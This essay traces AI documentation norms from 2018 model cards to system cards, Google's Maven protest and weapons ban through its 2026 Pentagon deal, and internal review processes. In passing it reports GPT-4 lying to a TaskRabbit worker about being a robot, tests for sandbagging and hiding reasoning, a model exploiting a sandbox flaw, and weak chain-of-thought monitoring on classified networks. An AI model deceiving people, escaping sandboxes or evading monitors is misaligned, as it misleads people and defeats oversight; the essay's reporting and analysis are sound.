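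The 2018 form depended on the heading that disappeared. Under it, developers were supposed to name the groups for which a model might perform differently and report results for each. OpenAI did discuss such differences for GPT-4, including weaker performance for speakers of some languages. But it published mostly examples of biased output, which it described as cherry-picked, and single rates for the whole model. On one standard test, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5. That is a large improvement, but the figure does not show whom the remaining toxic text was about. The 2018 toxicity card had tried to provide that kind of breakdown for its classifier.

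The explanation is partly technical. A smile detector has one task and an obvious set of people to test it on, while a chatbot does everything from writing code to giving tax advice, for all kinds of people. Nobody can list all its uses, so the labs mostly list the ones they forbid. Labs could still pick some common tasks and compare results across dialects or age groups. In Anthropic's card, the closest equivalents to the old analysis are about three pages on a bias benchmark, which tests whether a model's answers rely on stereotypes, and a short section on performance in different languages. The table of contents has no heading for results by users' age, sex or race.

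These documents also disclosed less about training. OpenAI (2023) withheld details of GPT-4's architecture, computing power and dataset construction from the technical report accompanying the system card, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. But if the safety reason was sincere, concern about dangerous models led OpenAI to leave some information out of these documents as well as add some.

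The line on data workers' pay is unusual, which makes it stronger evidence of influence than most of the matches. Gebru and colleagues had asked how much crowdworkers earned. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that its workers receive a market wage and can refuse unpleasant tasks. Anthropic promises, in a short section headed "Crowd workers", to use only platforms that share its belief in fair pay. Neither company gives an amount, so both address the topic of the datasheet question without answering it. The companies may have been responding to journalists who had criticized how AI companies paid such workers.

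The added length has changed who can use these documents. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to pursue remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that even the short form serves practitioners and regulators better than the people affected, and few of those people will read 200 pages. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, calls Anthropic's cards "giant doorstops" but finds that OpenAI discloses too little in its much shorter card for GPT-5.5. Anthropic now also publishes a summary table for each model, with a description, acceptable uses, release date and how to get access. This summary is closer in size and purpose to the 2018 card than the system card is, but it has no error rates by group.

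### What the safety community added

The clearest addition in system cards is the dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm. OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded to work on keeping advanced AI under human control. To test whether the model could survive by itself, ARC connected it to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this setup, with a little money and a cloud service account, could earn more money, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down.

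The model was not good at it, but one episode became famous. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal this, and it then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The episode is only anecdotal evidence about GPT-4, but documenting it was new, because the 2018 forms have no place for recording that a model misled somebody in pursuit of a goal.

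OpenAI disclosed that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the final version, which was better in some relevant ways. This is a serious limitation, because the GPT-4 card shows only that some earlier versions failed the test, and readers have to guess whether the released version would have failed too.

By 2026 these tests fill whole chapters. Anthropic gives 31 pages to evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written policy on catastrophic risks, and 49 to what it calls an alignment assessment. The assessment includes tests of whether the model lies under pressure, deliberately underperforms when tested for dangerous abilities, and can carry out a hidden task undetected. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at hidden tasks and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and takes this as weak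 evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The section on bias and integrity, which also covers elections and political even-handedness, is about seven pages long. In the GPT-4 card, bias and power-seeking each received roughly two pages.

Judging by page counts, the catastrophic-risk material appears to have grown much faster than the fairness material. Page counts are a crude measure, though, since a page on bias may matter more to a given reader than ten on sabotage.

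Labs also began to report findings against thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) included a scorecard and a rule that OpenAI could deploy only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 card has a similar structure for chemical and biological weapons. The company judges that Mythos 5.1 meets its CB-1 threshold, because the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but not CB-2, because it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Unlike with an error rate in a 2018 card, the developer has said beforehand what should follow from such a finding.

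The developer also sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated targets instead of people. Those objections are reasonable, but a reader might trust the conclusion more if someone outside Anthropic had drawn it.

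Outside testers are a partial answer. ARC's evaluation team later became an independent organization, METR. Its findings on Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model does not speed up AI research beyond the existing trend. Another external testing partner caught the model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, a closed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic reported the incident and rated it as low severity. Most of the evaluations still took place inside the company.

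### Does the form come from ethics and the content from safety?

The explicit citations and the chapters on catastrophic risk fit the view that the AI ethics community supplied the form of system cards and the existential-safety community supplied the newer content, but there are too many exceptions to state this without qualification.

The documentation form came from outside AI ethics. Gebru and colleagues took the datasheet from electronics. Mitchell and colleagues likened the model card to a reporting standard in medicine and based the entry on out-of-scope uses partly on warning labels for food and toys. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration had already required drug companies to break down trial results by age, race and gender. The researchers deserve credit for adapting these practices to machine learning, where they were missing. The form has since grown from a two-page card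 with nine fixed headings into a document that can run to 200 pages and is organized by type of risk. Its most recent structure, in which a threat leads to a test and the test to a judgment about a threshold, owes more to the safety community.

Some of the newer content came from ethics research. The GPT-4 card has a section on "harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service", which are terms from fairness research. A datasheet question from 2018 uses "quality of service issues" as an example of unfair treatment. Harms of representation include stereotypes and demeaning descriptions, which are a greater danger in a program that writes text than in one that detects smiles, so the ethics community's contribution here grew as the technology developed.

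Outside testing is another shared item. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that any standard could stop a developer from writing a misleading card, so they recommended third-party audits and "adversarial testing" as well. They also assumed that a developer would release a model only after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. This is less exact than a threshold, but it reflects the same idea that evidence should come before release.

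Much of the content of system cards belongs to neither community. OpenAI's red teams, which attack a system to find its flaws, follow a practice from computer security. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited experts from fairness and alignment research but also from chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. Specialists in weapons proliferation found that GPT-4 shortened some research by several hours compared with ordinary search engines. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes the later red teaming as building on this work and lists bias among its topics, alongside violence and self-harm. Anthropic's sections on child safety and eating disorders resemble the work of the trust and safety teams that social media companies have employed for years. Its 27 pages on whether the model might have welfare concern neither present harms to people nor catastrophe. Another 40 pages describe what the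 model can do, which is useful to customers and presumably helps Anthropic sell the model.

Security researchers are still adding to the forms. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) finds that datasheets already record some of what a security specialist needs and would require only a few more questions. The format is probably the ethics community's most durable contribution to the labs because other professions can extend it so easily.

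It would be more accurate to say that fairness researchers led people to expect a public account of a model's limits and set the first standard for what it should contain. Safety researchers later supplied most of the tests for catastrophic risk and got some of them factored into release decisions. Security and trust-and-safety specialists also contributed enough that dividing the credit between only these two groups would overstate what each did.

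### What matching text cannot prove

Documents can have matching headings because they share an earlier source. Anthropic corrects its cards in dated changelogs. In the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, one entry fixes a wrong statement about which test questions the company had trained on. This practice may come from the 2018 datasheet, which includes the question "Is there an erratum?", but software companies have kept changelogs for decades, and Anthropic would probably keep one even if nobody had ever proposed a datasheet.

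Even a citation doesn't show that the cited work was necessary. OpenAI might have published the same account of GPT-4's risks under another title if Mitchell and colleagues had written nothing. There is some reason to think so for the catastrophic-risk material, since Anthropic also publishes separate risk reports that don't use the card format. For the ordinary short card, the evidence suggests the opposite. Product teams at Microsoft and IBM were trying out datasheets by early 2020, when both companies had little to do with the existential-safety community. Ethics researchers could apparently get companies to document data and models without help from safety researchers, but there is no comparable evidence of safety researchers doing so alone.

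The documents also don't record who wanted each passage, whether a fairness researcher on staff, a large customer or a lawyer. Anthropic's 2026 card refers to obligations under Californian and European law, so at least some recent content has a legal motive that comparison with a 2018 paper would not reveal. Drafts, internal messages or the recollections of the people who wrote the GPT-4 card would be better evidence of who wanted what than further comparisons of headings.

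## Project Maven and Google's AI Principles, 2018 to 2026

The beginning and end of Google's ban on AI weapons are better documented than those of most lab norms. Thousands of employees signed the demand for the ban, so it is easier to find out who wanted it than who wanted a given passage in a system card. Google adopted the ban in June 2018 as part of its AI Principles, a public statement of what it would and would not do with AI. It dropped the ban in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models on classified networks.

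### The drone contract and the protest

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning. Its first job was to process drone video, which arrived faster than human analysts could watch it, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Google eyes*. Google signed a contract that September to supply AI tools for the work. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes the deal as part of a major push by Diane Greene, then head of Google Cloud, to sell cloud services to the government.

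Many employees learned of the Project Maven contract only in late February 2018, when someone shared information about it on an internal mailing list. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, made it public on March 6. By April, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. They asked him to cancel the contract and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to *Tech workers revolt* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

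Greene responded at a staff meeting before the middle of that month. She told employees that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. She also apologized for signing the Maven contract without such principles. Fortune (2018) attributes this account to people who spoke to the news site Defense One.

Outside academics joined the employees' protest in mid-May, when the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which researchers worried about autonomous weapons had helped to found, published an open letter of support. Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani, a professor who had once worked at Google, were among those who wrote it. More than 90 academics had signed when the letter came out, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and The Register's *Boffins urge Google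 to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018) counted nearly 300 soon afterwards. The signatories asked Google to end the contract and support a treaty against autonomous weapons. In ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, they also asked the company to promise not to develop military technologies at all.

About a dozen employees resigned at around the same time. On June 1, Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. That afternoon, one of the protesters sent a celebratory email to the petition's more than 4,000 signers, saying Greene had also ruled out similar Pentagon contracts (The Star (2018)). Google published its AI Principles six days later.

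The figures vary between reports. The Express Tribune cites an unnamed source for more than 6,400 signatures and at least 13 resignations, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports dozens of resignations. On any of these counts, very few of those who objected left the company. The protesters may also have had some support from senior management. ITPro's *A retrospective on Diane Greene's tenure as Google Cloud CEO* reports that, according to unnamed sources, Pichai sympathized with them while Greene resisted their demands.

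### Was the protest based on a misunderstanding?

SAN's *Some AI companies have ethics, but those ethics might not matter* summarizes an op-ed in which Greene later wrote that Google's tools analyzed recorded footage, not live video, for purposes such as finding landmines, disaster recovery and identifying objects. By her account, the Pentagon had explicitly prohibited fully automated offensive work, but employees still spread rumors that Google was helping the military to aim and fire weapons autonomously.

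Greene knew the contract far better than most of the petition's signers, and Google had insisted in 2018 that the work was "non-offensive". She also has an obvious interest in defending a deal she made. But even if she is right about every detail, she answers only some of the objections. The employees wanted no part in warfare technology of any kind, and software that picks out objects in drone footage can help a human analyst choose a target. The accuracy of the rumors hardly matters for the history of the norm, because a protest can cause a policy even if some of the protesters have the facts wrong.

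Greene's other argument is harder to dismiss. Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military contracts, took over Maven after Google left, and Greene says the program then grew to include the offensive targeting that Google's contract had excluded. In her view, the protest removed a relatively careful supplier without stopping the work. If she is right, the norm is worth much less to anyone who cares mainly about what happens on the battlefield. But she assumes that Google would have kept its restrictions through years of renewals, and the terms it accepted in 2026 give some reason to doubt that.

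### What Google promised in 2018

Google set out seven objectives for its AI applications:

1. Be socially beneficial.
2. Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias.
3. Be built and tested for safety.
4. Be accountable to people.
5. Incorporate privacy design principles.
6. Uphold high standards of scientific excellence.
7. Be made available for uses that accord with the other principles.

It then named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

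- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would still go ahead if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

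The bias objective falls within the AI ethics community's field. Google promised to try to avoid unjust effects on people, especially those related to race, gender, income, sexual orientation and several other characteristics. It added that telling fair from unfair bias is not always simple and differs across cultures, a problem similar to one that the 2014 fairness workshop had raised. Google cited nobody, but it employed many experts on the subject, including most of the people who proposed the model card that October.

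The Principles refer explicitly to either research field only once, in the safety objective. Google said it would try to develop its systems "in accordance with best practices in AI safety research", test some of them in constrained environments and monitor them after deployment. These commitments resemble the engineering agenda of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, several of whose authors had worked at Google, much more than they resemble Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence. The Principles do not mention catastrophe or extinction.

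The Maven protesters, who were writing about war, had not demanded the bias or safety objectives. Google apparently took the opportunity to gather several existing concerns into one document, so credit for the bias objective and the weapons ban should be assigned separately, even though both appeared on the same day. The weapons ban was also a stronger commitment than the bias and safety objectives, in which Google mostly promised to "seek" good results, leaving itself free to fall short.

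Even so, the employees got much less than they had asked for. They had wanted Google to stay out of warfare technology, but Google banned only technology whose principal purpose or implementation was to cause injury. It said in the same document that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. A tool for labeling objects in drone footage might well have passed this test, since its makers could argue that its principal purpose was analysis, and Google could then have adopted the Principles and kept Maven.

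The ban had some effect at first. Turner, an alignment researcher who later resigned from DeepMind, credits the Principles with Google's decision to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. But a later copy of Google's *AI Principles* adds a sentence at the end of the list of exclusions: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

### Who deserves the credit for the weapons ban

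The existential-safety community's claim to influence predates Maven. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms of the sale barred Google from using DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes, according to Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the lab and ran it until August 2026. In 2018, DeepMind and several senior people at Google signed a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, organized the pledge. The table compares these commitments with the Principles and Google's eventual contract with the Pentagon.

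| Date | Commitment | Who made it | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Terms of DeepMind's sale | Google, to DeepMind's founders | No military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology |
| June 2018 | AI Principles | Google | No technology whose principal purpose or implementation is injury; no surveillance against international norms |
| July 2018 | Pledge on lethal autonomous weapons | DeepMind and individual signers | No participation in or support for such weapons |
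| April 2026 | Classified contract | Google and the Pentagon | Any lawful government purpose, with a statement that some uses are not intended |

The terms DeepMind's founders negotiated in the sale to Google came first by four years. Hassabis later told his biographer that he had wanted to "ensure safety" without having to rely on trust, so it seems reasonable to count the terms as a safety contribution. But they covered only DeepMind's technology, and they did not prevent Google from signing the Maven contract three years later. The terms are about as close as the record comes to showing what the safety side achieved at Google by itself, which was to protect one lab while the rest of the company remained free to take military work.

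The pledge came out about a month after the Principles, so it cannot have caused them. Their wording also differs. Signers of the pledge objected to letting a machine decide to kill, while Google's ban also covered weapons under full human control if their main purpose was injury.

Earlier campaigning may have had more influence than either document. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, had already been speaking against autonomous weapons for years, and engineers who had heard him may have been quicker to object to Maven, though the evidence for this is only circumstantial. The two communities did cooperate in public when the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* publicized the academics' letter and quoted Suchman at length.

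One of the first academics to sign the open letter wrote in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018) that Google had released its Principles "following our joint action". The letter may have affected the wording or hastened the decision to leave Maven, but it did not start the drafting, because Greene had told staff about a month before the letter appeared that Google was drafting principles. The signatories also do not fit neatly into the AI ethics community. ICRAC's members include specialists in robotics, international relations, security and law as well as ethics, and Asaro and Suchman had testified on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Some of the credit belongs to an arms control tradition older than either research community.

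Most of the credit for the ban should go to the employees. They asked for a written policy, management promised one within weeks, and news reports at the time attributed Google's withdrawal from Maven to their opposition. Google had been defending the contract until then, and nothing suggests that it would have dropped it without them. Of the two research communities, the scholars deserve somewhat more credit for Google's own ban, because they publicly backed the employees while Google was still deciding. The safety side deserves more credit for DeepMind's earlier and stricter commitment. Neither community would have achieved much at Google as a whole without the several thousand employees, most of whom, as far as anyone can tell, belonged to neither.

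### How the ban ended

Before Google repealed the ban, some employees already doubted that the company was following it. In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus, worth about $1.2 billion. In May 2024 around 200 DeepMind employees, 5 percent of the lab, signed a letter urging Google to drop its military customers, who reportedly had access to DeepMind's AI through Google's cloud contracts. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* quotes one employee who said they had received "no meaningful response from leadership". Google replied that it was complying with its Principles and that the Israeli contract was not directed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

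On February 4, 2025, Hassabis and a colleague announced a new version of the Principles without the 2018 bans on weapons and surveillance, which had lasted a little over six and a half years. Hassabis later explained that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that Google needed to work with governments. He also insisted that "nothing's changed about our principles", because their fundamental idea had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

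The 2018 text offers some support for this, since Google promised to weigh benefits against risks in both its first objective and the first of its four exclusions. But the other three exclusions contain no such test. Google had said it would not build weapons whose principal purpose was injury, however large the benefits, and it later removed that commitment. Replacing a prohibition with case-by-case judgment is a change of principle, though a company may have good reasons for it.

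Google made this change a year before the Pentagon's toughest demands. The 2026 contract therefore did not violate any ban in force at the time, and nobody can know whether Google would have kept the original text under that pressure.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful use"

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept terms under which it could use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's existing $200 million contract restricted the use of its model for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until a Friday afternoon to drop these restrictions. He threatened to cancel the contract, to force Anthropic to supply its model under the Defense Production Act, and to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for compromised foreign firms.

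Critics pointed out that a limit to "lawful" uses still permits a lot. US surveillance law was written before AI could search bulk data and profile individuals, so a good deal of automated profiling may be legal. The government also makes the first judgment about what the law allows.

Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. The company filed two lawsuits. According to Turner, a judge called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", but SAN reports that Anthropic lost an appeal for a temporary block. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of the deadline. It claimed the agreement protected the same limits Anthropic had wanted, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

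Employees at several companies tried to help Anthropic. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a joint appeal for limits on military AI. Some researchers from competing labs, including Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case.

The next large protest at Google came in April. Hundreds of employees wrote to Pichai while he was still negotiating with the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They asked him to refuse all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They also wanted Google to disclose its existing military contracts and create a permanent ethics board that included employees, Quartz (2026) reports. About 600 people eventually signed, and IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly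 Ashamed'* reports that they included more than 20 directors and vice presidents.

Google signed the Pentagon deal anyway. Most reports put the letter before the deal, although Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, says the employees signed it afterwards. Under the contract, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the models are "not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others made similar deals.

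### Turner's campaign and resignation

Alex Turner had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years. After federal officers shot and killed two people in January 2026, he first tried to get Google to stop selling cloud services to US immigration agencies, then turned to the Pentagon negotiations. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened inside the company.

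His plan depended on a theory about leverage. He thought that Google could easily replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not Dean, who also co-led the work on Gemini, Google's main AI model. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge. Turner organized a petition to him, with about 250 signatures from research staff, and then met him for lunch in March. He had also written a 25-page proposal for Google to offer the Pentagon in place of unrestricted use. It had two main rules:

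- Google's AI would not help to select and engage targets without appropriate human control over each use of force. Purely defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, would be exempt.
- Google's AI would not turn bulk data into individual profiles of people who were not already subjects of an investigation.

A seven-member board under the chief scientist would review military contracts. Pichai could overrule it, but Google would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report. Turner hoped this would make it harder for management to weaken the rules quietly, as he thought it had done with the 2018 Principles.

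Dean did not take up the idea of heading the board. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but they never gave him an assessment. Turner also appealed to prominent researchers outside Google and criticized an international AI safety and ethics association that took no public position. He left Google on June 9 and published his essay in July.

Much of this account relies on Turner's word. He describes private conversations only briefly and warns readers that they cannot verify his descriptions. Nobody else has publicly confirmed that senior managers assured staff Google would never sign such a deal, or that Hassabis's staff let the proposal drop. Other parts have better support. The New York Times reported on the petition, Dean's signature on the legal brief is public, and the proposal is on Turner's website.

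Turner is guessing when he says that Dean could have stopped the deal and that Dean never threatened to leave. He reasons that a threat from Dean would have produced at least one binding restriction. It might have, but Pichai could also have decided that offending the Pentagon was worse than losing his chief scientist. Dean left in August to found a startup. Turner praised him for honoring the pledge but acknowledged that no public information connects his departure to the contract.

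There is better evidence that employees delayed the deal than that they could have prevented it. Turner quotes a March New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven after the 2018 protests. The legal brief added to their worries. Turner says he recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed it, so his claim to have increased the Pentagon's hesitation is plausible. The officials' concern also means that the 2018 protests were still affecting Google's reputation a year after the company deleted the ban.

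Turner's objections to the contract drew on both communities' concerns. He wrote mostly about the present harms of state killing and surveillance, but he also argued that the contract increased the risk of catastrophe. Safety researchers often check for deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google's staff cannot do this on a classified network, and the military would not by default have people trained to do it. A model trying to escape human control would then have weak supervision and powerful users.

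### Google's defense and the later resignations

In response to criticism, Google management told employees that giving the Pentagon access to commercial models under industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. In October 2026, a spokesperson told the BBC that Google reviews all public-sector contracts for compliance with its usage policies and AI Principles, and has channels for employees to raise concerns safely. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that Google has also cited the contract's language on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

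The reference to that language is the weakest part of the defense. The Next Web explains that classified systems are not connected to Google's network, so the company cannot see what users ask its models or what they do with the answers. Google also has no veto, so it could do little even if it learned of a use it disliked.

Google could argue more convincingly that its refusal would have changed little. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He thinks that a refusal by Google, together with Anthropic's, might have encouraged other companies to resist, but this is speculation too.

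Google also still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg. Google's official explanation was a lack of resources. A drone swarm is an obvious weapon, but a general-purpose model on a classified network has no fixed purpose to review in advance. A ban based on a product's "principal purpose" would have been hard to apply to such a model even if Google had kept it.

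The dispute continued after the contract. In May 2026, DeepMind employees in London began a union drive, which Nolan traces to the removal of the weapons ban the year before. They want Google to restore the ban, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service. René Mayrhofer, a Google director responsible for Android security, also resigned over the contract.

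In October the BBC reported two more departures from DeepMind. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had publicly criticized the contract in the spring, said that Google's oversight was not "sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified settings. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had signed the April letter, said that the company's growing military work made her ashamed to be there. She told the BBC that colleagues were afraid to speak, which Google disputes. IBTimes UK's article on the BBC report, *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, notes that there is no evidence of Google's models independently selecting targets, but the critics complain that Google might never find out if they did.

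### What one company's case can show

Google faced similar employee protests in 2018 and 2026 but backed down only in the first case. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judges that employees now have limited leverage, which fits the drop in signatures from about 4,000 to about 600. But by 2026 Google had also removed its ban, the government had just punished a company for refusing, and competitors were signing. Any of these changes might have been enough to produce the different outcome, and one company's history can't separate their effects.

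The case shows that the people who start a norm may not be the ones who defend it later. Safety researchers played only a small part in Google's ban in 2018. In 2026, one of them led an unusually persistent campaign for limits inside Google, and Anthropic, several of whose founders had worked on safety at OpenAI, accepted a heavy penalty for keeping its own limits. Some people in the existential-safety community therefore deserve credit for upholding limits on military AI, though not for originating Google's. The community's overall record is mixed. Hassabis secured the sale terms and signed the pledge, but later announced the end of the ban.

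The case is also a poor guide to how durable other lab norms are. Banning weapons work meant losing contracts and, by 2026, risking retaliation from the company's own government, while publishing a model card took a few weeks of staff time. Google's abandonment of its weapons ban is therefore poor evidence that it would stop publishing model cards, or that norms from outside the safety community are especially fragile.

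## Internal review: ethics reviews and safety reviews compared

A written ban on weapons work depends on the people who check projects against it. Ethics reviewers usually start from a proposed use and ask how it will affect people, while safety reviewers usually start from a model and ask whether it has become capable enough to help cause a catastrophe. AI companies publish more about these procedures than about their outcomes, so it is hard to tell how often reviewers have stopped anything.

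### Ethics reviews at Google and Microsoft

Jen Gennai founded Google's Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to apply the AI Principles to the company's products. Its reviewers included experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. Google also dates her work co-writing the Principles to 2017, before most employees had heard of Project Maven. If that date is right, the protest against Maven could explain the Principles' weapons ban but not the whole document.

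In 2023 the team carried out more than 500 reviews, including one of the chatbot Bard, according to an annual Google report cited by the news digest OODA Loop. That total does not show how many projects the reviewers changed or stopped. Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest in 2026 after an internal ethics review, one of the few cases in which outsiders can connect a review to a refusal.

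Google also sought outside advice. In March 2019 it announced an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year to discuss questions such as face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council about nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The council would only have had the power to advise, so its failure shows more about how hard it is to choose outside reviewers than about what they could achieve.

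Microsoft defined more clearly what triggers a review. Its staff must report a "sensitive use" if a system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Its Office of Responsible AI then examines the case. Microsoft's 2024 transparency report counted about 300 such cases in 2023.

At least one refusal is public. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had declined to sell face recognition to a California police agency that wanted to scan everyone its officers pulled over. Microsoft had concluded that the software would lead police to hold innocent women and minorities for questioning too often. A year earlier, Buolamwini and Gebru had published error rates for commercial gender classifiers, including Microsoft's. Smith's reasoning follows theirs so closely that the AI ethics community deserves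 much of the credit for the refusal.

### An audit in five stages

The most detailed public design for an ethics review comes from Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, among them Gebru and Mitchell. They wanted employees outside the product team to audit a system before launch, in a process that would be "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". It has five stages:

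1. Scoping: the auditors read the product plan, look at similar systems already in use, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They hardly touch the system itself.
2. Mapping: they record who is responsible for what and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a methodical list of the ways in which the system could foreseeably fail.
3. Artifact collection: they check that the development team has produced all the expected documents, including model cards and datasheets. In some cases they can make the team write the missing ones.
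4. Testing: they try to provoke the failures on their list and rate each risk as high, mid or low, based on its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers, and file a summary report with a record of the key decisions.

An audit like this can end a project. Raji and colleagues imagine a consultancy whose client wants software to screen for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. They conclude that the consultancy might have to stall or cancel the project. Management makes this decision, and the auditors' role is only to inform it.

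Raji and colleagues explain that most of the procedure comes from outside AI ethics. Checklists and failure analysis are standard in aerospace. The record of decisions comes from medical device makers, which US law requires to keep one. The model of an internal auditor with wide access to people and records comes from financial auditing.

Another argument for reviewing every project, even those that look safe, comes from aerospace. Raji and colleagues point out that the small probabilities of individual failures add up in a complex system. As an example with invented odds, if each of 500 approved projects had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one such failure would be 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent.

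Raji and colleagues don't say which systems a company should audit, because they wrote for people who had already decided to conduct an audit. They also set no limit for an acceptable result, such as how much worse a classifier may perform for one group than for another. Safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and the paper suggests that ethics auditors could develop something similar. A frontier safety framework is an attempt to settle both matters for catastrophic risks, since reaching a threshold starts the review and determines which safeguards the model needs.

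### Safety reviews at the labs

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes two review bodies. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and outside collaborations against Google's AI Principles. Its chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by the lab's co-founder Shane Legg, works with it on extreme risks from powerful future systems. DeepMind's catastrophic-risk specialists therefore work alongside a body that must also consider unfair bias. The company's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) similarly discusses how AI could worsen existing problems, together with new dangers such as AI-assisted weapons development.

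The reviewers' main evidence on severe risks comes from early-warning tests, which are meant to show when a model is approaching a dangerous capability. Google may bring in outside evaluators if it needs their expertise. The tests are specialized work, and a Google DeepMind job notice for a chemist describes the role as pivotal in deciding when and how the company releases its most advanced systems.

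It is unclear whether either council can veto a release. DeepMind describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as "advising and partnering" with teams, which sounds weaker than a veto. King was firmer in an interview for Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), saying that Google would not launch a model at a critical capability level without appropriate mitigations. She also said that no model had reached such a level, so the promise was still untested.

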